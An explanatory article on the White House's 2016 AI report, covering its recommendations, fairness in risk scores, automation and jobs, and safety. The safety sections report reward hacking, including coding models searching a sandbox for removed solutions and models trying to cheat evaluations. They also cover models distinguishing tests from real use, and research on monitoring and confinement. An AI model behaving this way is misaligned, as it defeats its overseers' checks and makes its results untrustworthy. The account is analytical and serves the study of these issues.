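# Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence: the Obama White House's 2016 report

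## How the White House came to write a report on AI in 2016

The Obama White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. The report covers what artificial intelligence (AI) could do at the time, how people inside and outside government were using it, and the policy questions it raised. It contains 23 recommendations, most of them to federal agencies. A plan for federally funded AI research accompanied the report, and a study of automation and jobs followed in December.

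Two bodies in the Executive Office of the President were responsible for the report. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976, advises the president on science and technology. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) coordinates science policy across federal agencies through committees of their representatives. OSTP's director also manages the NSTC. Neither body regulates industry or awards research grants, so the report's recommendations weren't binding. An agency that wanted to follow one had to use its own legal powers and money from Congress. Obama had exactly 100 days left in office when the report came out, so most of the follow-through would fall to the next administration.

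### AI as the report's authors saw it

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* gives no single definition of AI, because practitioners didn't agree on one. Some meant any computer system whose behaviour people would ordinarily think requires intelligence. Others meant a system that takes suitable actions to reach its goals in whatever circumstances it meets. The boundary also moves, because engineers tend to stop calling a solution AI once they know how to solve the problem.

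Most of the recent progress came from machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from data. The report's example is a company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. In an older "expert system", programmers would have interviewed specialists and written their rules into code. With machine learning, the company starts with past log-ins labeled fraudulent or legitimate and splits them into a training set and a test set. An engineer picks a model, a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. The engineer also picks an objective function, a formula that scores any setting of those numbers. The score is typically higher when the resulting rule is simple and matches the training data. Training is the search for settings that score well. The company then uses the test set to check whether the rule works on cases not used in training.

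Deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind the most impressive results, stacks many layers of simple units. In image recognition, the first layer finds simple patterns, the next finds patterns among those, and so on, sometimes through more than a hundred layers. The report acknowledged that a trained model could label an image of random noise as a specific object with high confidence. It also acknowledged that although engineers could inspect every number in a model, there were usually too many for anyone to explain why it reached a given decision.

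*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* dated the current wave of progress to about 2010 and attributed it to more data, better algorithms and faster computers, each building on the others. Its main evidence was ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition contest in which the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, against about 5% for people. These figures cover one error measure on one task, identifying what a photograph depicts, so they don't show that computers could see as well as people in general. But the speed of the improvement had surprised experts.

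*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* classed all of this as narrow AI, meaning systems for particular applications such as translation, strategy games or driving. It used the term general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), for a notional future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. According to the report, each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, and decades of attempts to extend narrow systems into general ones had made little progress. It put general AI at least decades away.

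### The workshops

The White House had already addressed some of these issues in three reports on "big data". Two came out in May 2014, one of them by the president's council of science advisers, and dealt with large datasets and privacy. The third, in May 2016, dealt with algorithms and civil rights. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* builds on all three and acknowledges that it raises the same concerns about fairness and accountability. Those concerns apply to AI because machine learning depends on large datasets, and a model that learns from biased decisions can repeat the bias.

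The AI work began on 3 May 2016, when Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced a series of workshops and an interagency working group in a White House blog post. The report later reused the post's title, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Felten gave as reasons AI's effects on jobs, safety and regulation, and its capacity to behave in surprising ways. Fortune (2016) described the workshops as a discussion of pros and cons, and mentioned autonomous weapons among the possible harms.

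The working group became the NSTC's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which wrote the report. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at OSTP, was its executive secretary. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, from the Central Intelligence Agency to the Social Security Administration, as did seven White House offices. The NSTC's Committee on Technology reviewed the text and agreed with it. John Holdren, the president's science adviser and OSTP's director, signed the cover letter with Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer.

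OSTP held five public workshops in about six weeks, each with partners:

- Seattle, 24 May: law and governance, with the University of Washington and the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff.
- Washington, 7 June: AI for social good, with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and the Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for computing researchers.
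- Palo Alto, 23 June: emerging topics and benefits to society, with Stanford University, during an international summit on entrepreneurship.
- Pittsburgh, 28 June: safety and control, with Carnegie Mellon University.
- New York, 7 July: social and economic impacts, with New York University and the National Economic Council.

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington event online. Some of what they heard went almost directly into the report. According to Wright and Hager (2016), in *White House OSTP Report*, the Washington sessions covered cities, the environment, health and public welfare, and the report draws on all of them. Its chapter on public benefits includes traffic management and whale tracking, both from that workshop. In New York, Jason Furman, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said that the biggest worry about AI was not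 having enough of it. The subcommittee used his remark to argue for more research money.

### What the public asked for

OSTP published its call for written comments, *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on 27 June. It listed eleven topics, including safety and control, training datasets, gaps in research and universities' trouble keeping AI faculty. Comments were limited to 2,000 words and due by 22 July. At that point a public report was only a possibility, which the workshops "may feed into".

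Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses on 6 September. The responses, collected in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), vary widely. One submission reads, in full, "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A self-described truck driver warned that AI would automate one of the most common jobs in the country. Slightly fewer than 161 people responded, since one person sent three comments in a row and a student's comment appears twice.

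Trade associations and free-market think tanks mostly asked for restraint. The Software & Information Industry Association wrote that existing discrimination law already applied to AI and that a duty to audit every statistical model would be too broad. It gave the example of the credit scores that car insurers use. A 2007 federal study had found that the scores predicted risk, that disadvantaged groups scored lower and paid more, and that no alternative predicted risk as well while affecting those groups less. The association thought the scores would pass the existing legal test but admitted that many people still found them unfair. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted government to step in only once harm became a realistic prospect. The Mercatus Center's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a comment with the same title as the White House report, argued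 for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies by default.

Groups worried about the long term wrote in too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of very capable AI, published extracts in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). MIRI chose them for their bearing on safety, so they give no idea of how much of the whole collection dealt with it. They do show what these groups wanted, which was mainly research. Nick Bostrom, for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, named four topics that were ready for funding:

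- scalable oversight, or keeping a system's behaviour as intended when human feedback is scarce;
- interruptibility, or making sure a system has no incentive to resist being switched off;
- reward hacking, where a system takes its objective too literally, for instance by causing problems so as to earn rewards for solving them;
- value learning, or working out what people want without their spelling it out.

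Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory less than a year old, asked for early public funding of work on value alignment, which means matching an AI system's goals to those of the people it is meant to serve. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, wanted more money for a long list of safety topics. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to be trained to look for ways their own systems could fail, as computer security specialists do.

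The sceptics and the worriers didn't always address each other's arguments. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines could become sentient. Nate Soares rejected that idea in MIRI's comment. MIRI was concerned that a machine, even one without consciousness, might pursue its programmed goals too well when those goals were not quite what its designers had intended.

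Commenters agreed more on practical matters than this suggests. AAAI told OSTP that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, yet it called for a funded discipline of AI safety engineering. It also suggested that government consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. MIRI recommended against broad regulation, and the subcommittee concluded that this was the general consensus of the commenters. That seems a fair reading of the organised groups, but the commenters had selected themselves, and some members of the public wanted more regulation, including one who asked for legislation to put AI technology in the public domain.

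### Three documents and 23 recommendations

The subcommittee split the work. The report covered policy in general, and *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), hereafter the R&D plan, covered research spending. A separate White House working group studied jobs and wages in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016), hereafter the economics report. According to Popular Science's *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, the report and the R&D plan were released on the same day, although the R&D plan's covering letter is dated 13 October.

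The subcommittee ordered the R&D plan on 15 June 2016, which gave a task force about four months to write it. Lynne Parker, a division director at the National Science Foundation, and Jason Matheny, director of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, led the task force. Its members came from the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health, NASA and other agencies that pay for or use AI research. They drew on the workshops, the public comments and data requested from every agency that invests in information technology research.

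The plan's seven strategies are to invest in AI research for the long term; develop good ways for people and AI systems to work together; understand and address AI's ethical, legal and social implications; make AI systems safe and secure; build shared public datasets and test environments; measure AI through standards and benchmarks; and find out what research workforce the country needs. Neither the report nor the plan was binding. The plan's covering letter leaves each agency to follow its own mission and budget, and to coordinate so that the overall portfolio fits the strategy.

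The task force wanted federal money to go to research that industry was unlikely to fund. A company that pays for basic research bears the whole cost, while everyone, including its competitors, can use the results. Companies therefore do less of it than would be good for the country, and the gap is widest where the payoff is distant or there is no consumer market. The report cited economic studies that put research spending, across all fields, at between a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for growth.

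Federal spending on unclassified research in AI-related technologies was about $1.1 billion in 2015, and the preliminary estimate for 2016 was $1.2 billion. These are best read as order-of-magnitude figures, because they exclude classified work and "AI-related", like "AI", has no precise definition.

The report's recommendations follow the order of its chapters and fall into nine themes. "Milestones" in the table are achievements that would signal a large advance in AI, especially one suggesting that general AI is near.

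| Theme | Numbers | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 1–2 | Socially useful applications of AI; open government data for training AI systems |
| Government's own use | 3–4 | More capacity in key agencies, perhaps through units modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; a network of AI practitioners across government |
| Regulation and transport | 5–9 | Senior technical experts in rule-making; staff exchanges; shared safety data; automated air traffic management; evolving rules for self-driving vehicles and drones |
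| Monitoring | 10–12 | Regular reports to senior officials, especially on milestones; a watch on other countries; updates from industry |
| Research | 13 | Priority for basic and long-term AI research |
| Workforce | 14 | A study of how to increase the size, quality and diversity of the AI workforce |
| Economy | 15 | A follow-on report on automation and jobs |
| Fairness and safety | 16–19 | Evidence that systems used in decisions about individuals are effective and fair, including those bought with federal grants; ethics in university and school courses; a mature field of AI safety engineering |
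| International affairs and security | 20–23 | A strategy for international engagement; closer research ties abroad; joint planning for AI and cybersecurity; a single policy on autonomous weapons |

Four of the 23 recommendations are at least partly for people outside the federal government: numbers 1 (private institutions), 12 (industry), 18 (schools and universities) and 19 (professional societies). Many of the rest use noncommittal verbs such as "explore" and "consider", and number 13 supports a "steady increase" in research funding without naming a sum. Only number 15 has a deadline, the end of 2016, which the White House met with the economics report.

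## What the report advised on regulation, fairness and jobs

### Existing rules first

The subcommittee proposed neither an AI law nor an AI agency. It wanted the agencies already responsible for a product, such as a car or an aircraft, to stay responsible when the product contains AI. Under the method that the National Science and Technology Council published, a regulator would proceed roughly as follows:

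1. Weigh the risks that AI removes against the risks that it adds.
2. If existing rules cover that kind of risk, ask whether they already deal with it well enough.
3. If they don't, adapt them.
4. If the changes would raise compliance costs or slow down useful products, look for ways to lower those costs without harming safety or fair competition.

Most commenters opposed broad regulation and had asked for a similar approach. They thought the goals and structure of existing rules were sound, so agencies only needed to adapt the details. The weak point is step 2, which assumes that some agency already oversees the risk. The subcommittee gave no procedure for a risk that no agency oversees.

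The method also requires regulators who understand the technology. An official who doesn't know how machine learning fails can't judge whether a rule written for human drivers still covers the risks of self-driving cars. The report recommends that agencies give technical experts a senior role in setting rules, alongside people who know the existing regulations (Recommendation 5). It also recommends that they use every available way of hiring and exchanging staff, such as an existing programme for temporary exchanges with universities and state governments (Recommendation 6).

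### How many miles show that a car is safe?

The subcommittee's main example was the self-driving car, which could remove large risks but also add new ones. *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock that the research institute RAND published in April 2016, reports that human error causes more than 90% of US crashes and that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal ones. The added risks include hacking and the many odd situations that people handle without much thought. For instance, a program that simply obeys every traffic law won't cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident, as a skilled driver would.

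The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already set safety standards for cars and could recall dangerous ones. In September 2016 the Obama administration added a policy for automated vehicles. It included a 15-point safety assessment for developers, a model policy for states, and limited exemptions so that companies could test unusual designs. Recommendation 9 was that the Department of Transportation keep developing its rules for automated vehicles and drones as the technology changed. For example, from August 2016 licensed operators could fly small drones commercially, but only by day, within sight, no higher than 400 feet and not over people, and the Federal Aviation Administration planned to relax these limits as evidence of safe flying came in.

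This evidence is hard to get for cars because human drivers so rarely kill people, with about one death for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. The subcommittee called matching that record "a formidable challenge" but didn't calculate how much driving it would take to prove that a car had done so.

The calculation is short. Suppose a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, so that each mile carries a 1 in 100 million chance of a death. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is

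(1 − 1/100,000,000)^*n* ≈ e^(−*n*/100,000,000).

At 100 million miles, the chance of no deaths is still 37%, so a fleet no better than human drivers would often get that far without a death by luck. Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers requires this chance to fall to 5%, which happens when *n*/100,000,000 equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The fleet therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock used a slightly higher death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

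Showing that the fleet's death rate is no worse than the human rate would take 300 million miles if there were no deaths, and about 474 million if there were one. Measuring the rate to within 20% is harder and would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. By then, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles. Human drivers would cover that distance without a death almost 99% of the time, so doing the same was almost no evidence of safety. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not be enough for statistical conclusions about safety.

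Less serious accidents are far more common than fatal ones, so developers can measure them sooner. Americans report 77 injuries and 190 crashes for every 100 million miles driven. By the same formula, a fleet needs about 4 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, to show that it is no worse than human drivers on that measure. Near misses would presumably add evidence even faster. But nobody was collecting such data consistently. The car industry had no equivalent of the airlines' system for sharing safety data, and states and localities recorded non-fatal accidents in different ways, if at all. Under Recommendation 7, the Department of Transportation should work with companies and researchers on sharing more data, as far as consumer privacy allows. Shared data would also help engineers build safer cars, because a machine-learning system is more likely to handle a rare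 situation correctly if its training data include a similar one.

Data sharing helps less than these numbers suggest. Crash counts predict deaths well only if automated cars crash in roughly the same ways as human drivers do. Pooled mileage from several companies shows only how safe their cars are on average. The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout, which is false as soon as a company updates its software. A safety researcher accepted this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, but still found such calculations useful for exposing overoptimistic claims. The researcher objected instead that Kalra and Paddock had counted only mileage as evidence. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the researcher preferred to ask how much road mileage adds to the confidence developers already have.

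### Biased systems from unbiased developers

The subcommittee's advice on fairness was about AI systems that make or inform important decisions about people, such as who gets bail or a job. It said that a system can be biased even if its developers are not. Biased data can cause this, as when a hiring model repeats a company's past preferences.

Unfairness can also arise, less obviously, without biased data. The subcommittee took its example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Some websites require real names and use a model to catch false ones. Invented names are often fanciful, so the model may learn that a first name that appears only once in the data is probably false.

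Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has 10,000 honest users, and that 100 of them belong to a minority with its own first names. These 100 people have 80 different names among them. One person per name accounts for 80 people, and the other 20 can duplicate at most 20 of the names. At least 60 people therefore have a unique name, and the model wrongly flags them. The 9,900 majority users have more names in common, and perhaps only 99 of them, or 1%, have a unique one.

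The model would still do well in an ordinary test. If the site also had 100 fake accounts, 90 of them with unique names, and the model flagged exactly 60 minority users, it would classify 9,931 of the 10,100 accounts correctly, or more than 98%. The model flags these users because their group is small, so its names repeat less often. This happens even though nobody singled out the minority and the data represent the site's users accurately.

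High overall accuracy can therefore hide serious failures. The subcommittee cited a photo-captioning program that did well overall but labeled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla". Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the best protection at the time was to list many possible bad outcomes and write tests for each. Testers can also give a system made-up cases that differ in only one attribute and see whether the result changes. They can do this without understanding the model, which matters because several workshop speakers wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, but AI experts warned that this would be difficult.

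### The dispute over risk scores

Workshop speakers often brought up software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Some judges used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of one commercial tool, COMPAS, in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS rated black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, so the scores meant the same thing for both. The subcommittee mentioned ProPublica's evidence but not Northpointe's reply.

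Both could be right about the numbers. The table gives an invented example in which a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged people who don't | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
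| Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags | 40% | 10% |

The flags meet Northpointe's standard because flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups. But people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, which is ProPublica's complaint.

This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of those people whom the tool catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags is

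*c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *p* differs between two groups, a tool can't have the same *c*, *v* and false alarm rate in both unless it produces no false alarms. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in October 2016, the same month as the report. Better software can reduce errors, but as long as some false alarms remain, someone has to choose which kind of equality to give up. The value of *p* is also open to dispute, because the data usually record new arrests or charges, which depend partly on where the police look.

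Under recommendation 16, federal agencies that use AI in important decisions about individuals should take extra care that the systems are effective and fair, by checking that they meet their specifications (verification) and their users' needs (validation). Under recommendation 17, agencies that give state and local governments grants for such systems should review the grant terms to ensure that the systems are transparent enough and backed by evidence that they work and are fair. This could matter more than recommendation 16, since states and localities run most American police forces, courts and prisons.

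Neither recommendation defines fairness, so a vendor could meet the terms of a grant with evidence like Northpointe's even as a critic objected with evidence like ProPublica's. The recommendations also do not cover private employers and lenders.

### Who would lose work

Recommendation 14 was to study how to train more AI researchers, specialists and users, and how to make the workforce better and more diverse. Women made up 18% of computer science graduates, down from 37% in 1984, and less than 14% of the participants at a leading AI conference in 2015. The subcommittee linked diversity to fairness because commenters had argued that a wider range of people would help developers avoid biased algorithms. It thought the subject needed more research.

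Recommendation 15 led to the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, published on 20 December 2016. It cites estimates that 9% to 47% of US jobs are under threat over the next decade or two. The high figure comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who estimated which whole occupations AI could replace. The low figure comes from researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They looked at the tasks within each job and concluded that AI would change many jobs but fully replace few.

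Shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6% of US jobs every three months, and other businesses create slightly more. Even the high figure of 47% is less alarming by comparison, because spread evenly over ten years it would be a little over 1% every three months. But the losses might come suddenly, or all in a few occupations whose workers can't easily move to others. Workers who lost their jobs in earlier upheavals were often still earning at least 10% less a decade later.

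The White House economists expected low-paid workers to suffer most. Using Frey and Osborne's ratings, they wrote that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31% of those paying $20 to $40 and 4% of those paying more. But they labeled the same figures in their chart as the median probability of automation. A median probability of 83% doesn't mean that 83% of low-paid jobs would be affected, so the exact percentages are hard to interpret, although the ranking is clear either way. The OECD figures show a similar pattern by education, with 44% of American workers without a high school degree in highly automatable jobs, compared with only 1% of those with a bachelor's degree or more.

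For their one detailed case, the economists counted the people in each driving occupation and estimated what share of the jobs automated vehicles could threaten. The share was 80% to 100% for long-haul and other heavy trucks, but only 30% to 40% for school buses, because the driver also looks after children. The total was 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs, more than half of them in heavy trucks. The total doesn't account for any new jobs, and the economists thought the change could take decades.

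The expectation about low-paid work has not held up well. It rested on the view that social intelligence, creativity and judgement would stay human strengths, and well-paid jobs tend to need more of these. Language models have since become good at writing and programming, much of which is graduate work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined US payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen relative to that of older workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development and customer service. Software developers are well paid and customer service agents mostly aren't, so low pay doesn't explain the pattern. The study can't fully rule out other causes, such as changes in hiring after the pandemic. The White House economists did recognise that their forecast might fail, because high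 salaries give companies a reason to automate expensive work, as when tax software let less-skilled preparers replace accountants.

### The proposed remedies

The Executive Office of the President grouped its remedies under three strategies: invest in AI, educate and train people, and support workers who lose out. Obama had already proposed many of them, such as two free years of community college. The most specific new figure was for job training. The United States spent 0.1% of its national income on training and similar help for jobseekers, compared with an average of 0.6% in other OECD countries. Raising the main federal training budget from $3 billion to $18 billion a year would match Germany's spending as a share of national income and pay for 2.5 million more people to retrain each year, at $6,000 each.

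The economists wanted every state to offer 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, with up to 52 more where unemployment was high. They backed wage insurance, which would cover up to half of the lost pay when someone had to take a lower-paid job. They also proposed a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and higher taxes on capital gains, since AI might shift income from workers to owners.

Obama's economists rejected replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Jason Furman, his chief economist, argued that most people would still be employable and that the difficulty would be matching them with the new jobs. He thought a basic income would mean giving up on keeping people in work. His argument assumed that automation would affect jobs much as it had in the past. The economists acknowledged that AI might instead replace most human labor and that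 society would then need another way to distribute income, but they considered this speculative and left the response to future policymakers.

### Too light a touch?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2017), Cath, Wachter and colleagues compared the US report with two others from 2016, by committees of the European Parliament and the British House of Commons. They found that none of the three had a long-term vision of what AI should do for society. They accused the subcommittee of relying on unstated free-market assumptions, and of trying to fit "new round pegs into old square holes" by putting AI under existing rules. In their view, the subcommittee also asked for transparency without recommending how to achieve it, and didn't specify who would have the authority to declare a dataset unbiased. They warned that government could use ethics courses for engineers to hand its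 own responsibility to companies and citizens.

The other two committees did propose new institutions. The Europeans wanted an agency for robotics and AI and a register of smart robots. The British wanted a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, which Cath and colleagues called an excellent idea, while disclosing their own ties to the institute. But the European report covered only AI inside robots, and the British committee also favored light regulation. Cath and colleagues also credited the Americans for their public workshops and for being the only ones with a detailed research strategy. Two members of the team co-wrote *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), which compared later EU and US strategies and concluded that both needed to improve, especially the American one.

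Some of the criticism seems too harsh. The subcommittee couldn't create a new agency, because that would have taken an act of Congress, and the agency's staff would have had to learn about cars, aircraft and medicine from scratch. Kalra and Paddock, who had no part in the report, also wanted rules that would evolve with the technology. The subcommittee described several ways to examine an opaque system, including testing it with made-up cases and publishing its design, although it didn't require agencies to use any of them. The complaint about free markets fits the chapter on regulation much better than it fits the economics report, which supported unions and higher taxes on capital.

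The criticism about authority is harder to answer. A risk score can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another, so an agency that asks only for "evidence of fairness" lets whoever supplies the evidence, usually the vendor, choose the measure.

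## The 2016 judgement on safety and general AI, and how it has held up

### From the closed world to the open world

Safety raised much the same difficulty as fairness. In both cases, according to the National Science and Technology Council, developers need evidence strong enough to justify other people's confidence that unintended failures are unlikely. AI experts at the workshops said that worries about safety and control were among the main obstacles to using AI in the real world.

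The subcommittee located much of the problem in the move out of the laboratory. A laboratory is a "closed world", where the designers know more or less what the system will encounter. Outside is an "open world" of objects and situations that nobody planned for. To show what can go wrong there, the subcommittee quoted five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot:

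- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it detects no mess, so it disables its own vision or covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away a candy wrapper but keep a stray phone, although people can't check every such choice.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out mopping methods without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
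- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

Side effects and reward hacking both come from a badly chosen objective function. For example, a system loses no points for breaking a vase if the scoring formula leaves the vase out. Scalable oversight is a problem even when the designers know what they want, because checking whether the system is doing it may take too much time or money to do often.

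Ten years later, reward hacking is a routine finding. Developers now train coding models partly by rewarding them when their code passes hidden tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave such models hard programming tasks in a sealed sandbox from which the solutions had been removed. Nearly every model searched for the solutions anyway, sometimes as far as the edges of the sandbox. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this, so the result doesn't give a rate for everyday use. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had more on harder versions. The British government's AI Security Institute looked for prohibited actions in its own evaluations and treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. The Decoder reported that every frontier model in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to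 cheat.

The subcommittee's remedy was to make AI more like older kinds of engineering. In its account, engineering fields tend to start with talented amateurs working by intuition, then skilled practitioners develop rules of thumb for commercial products, and eventually professionals work from established theory. Machine learning was still partly a craft, whereas builders of aircraft and power plants already knew how to manage risk and make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Recommendation 19, the subcommittee asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work together towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering", but it gave no federal agency a task.

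### The R&D plan's longer view

The National Science and Technology Council's R&D plan did give federal research a role. Its Strategy 4, on safety and security, starts by explaining why AI systems are hard to make safe. They can face more situations than anyone can test. Systems that keep learning after release may change unpredictably. Programmers may fail to turn their goals into instructions, and people may respond to a system in ways that make it less safe.

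Most of the research the plan proposed concerned existing systems. It included better explanations of their decisions, better checks that they work, and defences against attackers who contaminate training data or alter an object so that a system misidentifies it. One of the plan's examples was a NASA program that flags unusual readings from equipment. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing the program on a military transport plane and almost immediately saved ten times that amount in maintenance and delays.

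The last paragraph of Strategy 4 is about something else. It notes that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. To keep such systems safe, the plan called for research on

- monitoring systems that check whether behaviour still fits the designers' original goals;
- confinement, meaning ways to stop a system from getting out while people evaluate it;
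- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want;
- goals that provably survive when a system rewrites its own code.

This goes further than the report, which presents self-improvement as something that "some predict" and adds in a note that runaway growth in intelligence may not be possible. The plan treats the possibility of such growth as a reason to start research, as several groups worried about the long term had asked, without saying that it is likely. But this is one paragraph in a plan of about 40 pages, and it came with no budget.

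### Why superintelligence was to have little effect on policy

The report itself described the feared outcome plainly. Machines might improve themselves until people could no longer understand or control them, which would leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The NSTC's Committee on Technology nevertheless concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Its argument runs as follows:

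1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. For the near to medium term, the right federal policies are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best way to prepare for long-term risks is to tackle the milder risks of existing AI, such as those to security and privacy, while also funding some research on the longer term.
4. The fears should therefore have little effect on current policy.

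The committee added that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence, but that this concern shouldn't be "the main driver" of AI policy. This is a weaker conclusion, because a concern can greatly affect a policy without being its main driver.

If the right policies were exactly the same in both cases, the conclusion would follow at once, and officials wouldn't need to know how likely the fears were to come true. The trouble is the word "almost". Suppose that a measure costs *C* in any case and prevents expected harm worth *B* if the fears are justified. If *p* is the probability that they are, the measure is worth adopting when

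*p* × *B* > *C*.

To use invented numbers, suppose a measure costs $1 billion and, if the fears are justified, lowers the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Then *B* is $100 billion, and the measure pays for itself as long as *p* is above 1%. Two sets of policies could differ only in this measure, and that difference could still matter more than everything they have in common.

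Some measures do depend on whether the fears are justified. The clearest example is a rule that a company may not train a model above a certain level of ability until it can show that it can control the model. If no AI system could ever escape control, such a rule would mostly delay useful products. The R&D plan's research on goals that survive self-modification also depends on the fears, so the White House's own advice contained at least one small exception to the claim.

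Capability thresholds are a less clear case. Under a threshold, a developer commits to add safeguards or stop if tests show that a model has some dangerous ability. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as their models improve. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A threshold for that purpose makes sense even if superintelligence is impossible, because the danger comes from people misusing the model.

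The best defence of the committee is that it was giving advice for the near to medium term, and with general AI decades away, adopting a training limit in 2016 instead of later would probably have achieved almost nothing. Nobody knew which abilities to measure or where to set the limit, so it would have either restrained nobody or held back harmless work on image recognition. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Even MIRI, which took the fears as seriously as anyone, advised against broad regulation in 2016 and mainly wanted research.

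Under that defence, the claim about policies depends on the claim about when general AI will arrive. The closer general AI gets, the more harmful a delay becomes and the less the two sets of policies have in common. The committee didn't say when its advice would stop applying.

The idea that work on present risks builds capacity for later ones has held up fairly well. Reward hacking is a nuisance in today's coding tools and could lead to disaster in a more capable system, so research on it helps with both. But the 2016 advice relied heavily on testing, which works only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between the two, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Experience with bail software or self-driving cars would not have prepared a regulator for this problem.

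### How Obama and a reviewer treated the question

Obama discussed AI with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, in an interview that Wired published on the same day as the report. MIT News reported that Obama had agreed to guest-edit the magazine's November issue and chose to talk with Ito. Ito argued that AI was no longer only a matter for computer scientists, because society had to decide which values to build into it. Obama regretted that the country's commitment to basic research had diminished. *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships* (Madanapalle, 2016) reports that Obama saw embedding human values in AI as a challenge, for instance when a self-driving car has to choose whom to protect. This example treats value alignment as a problem for ordinary products, which fits the report's emphasis on risks that were already visible.

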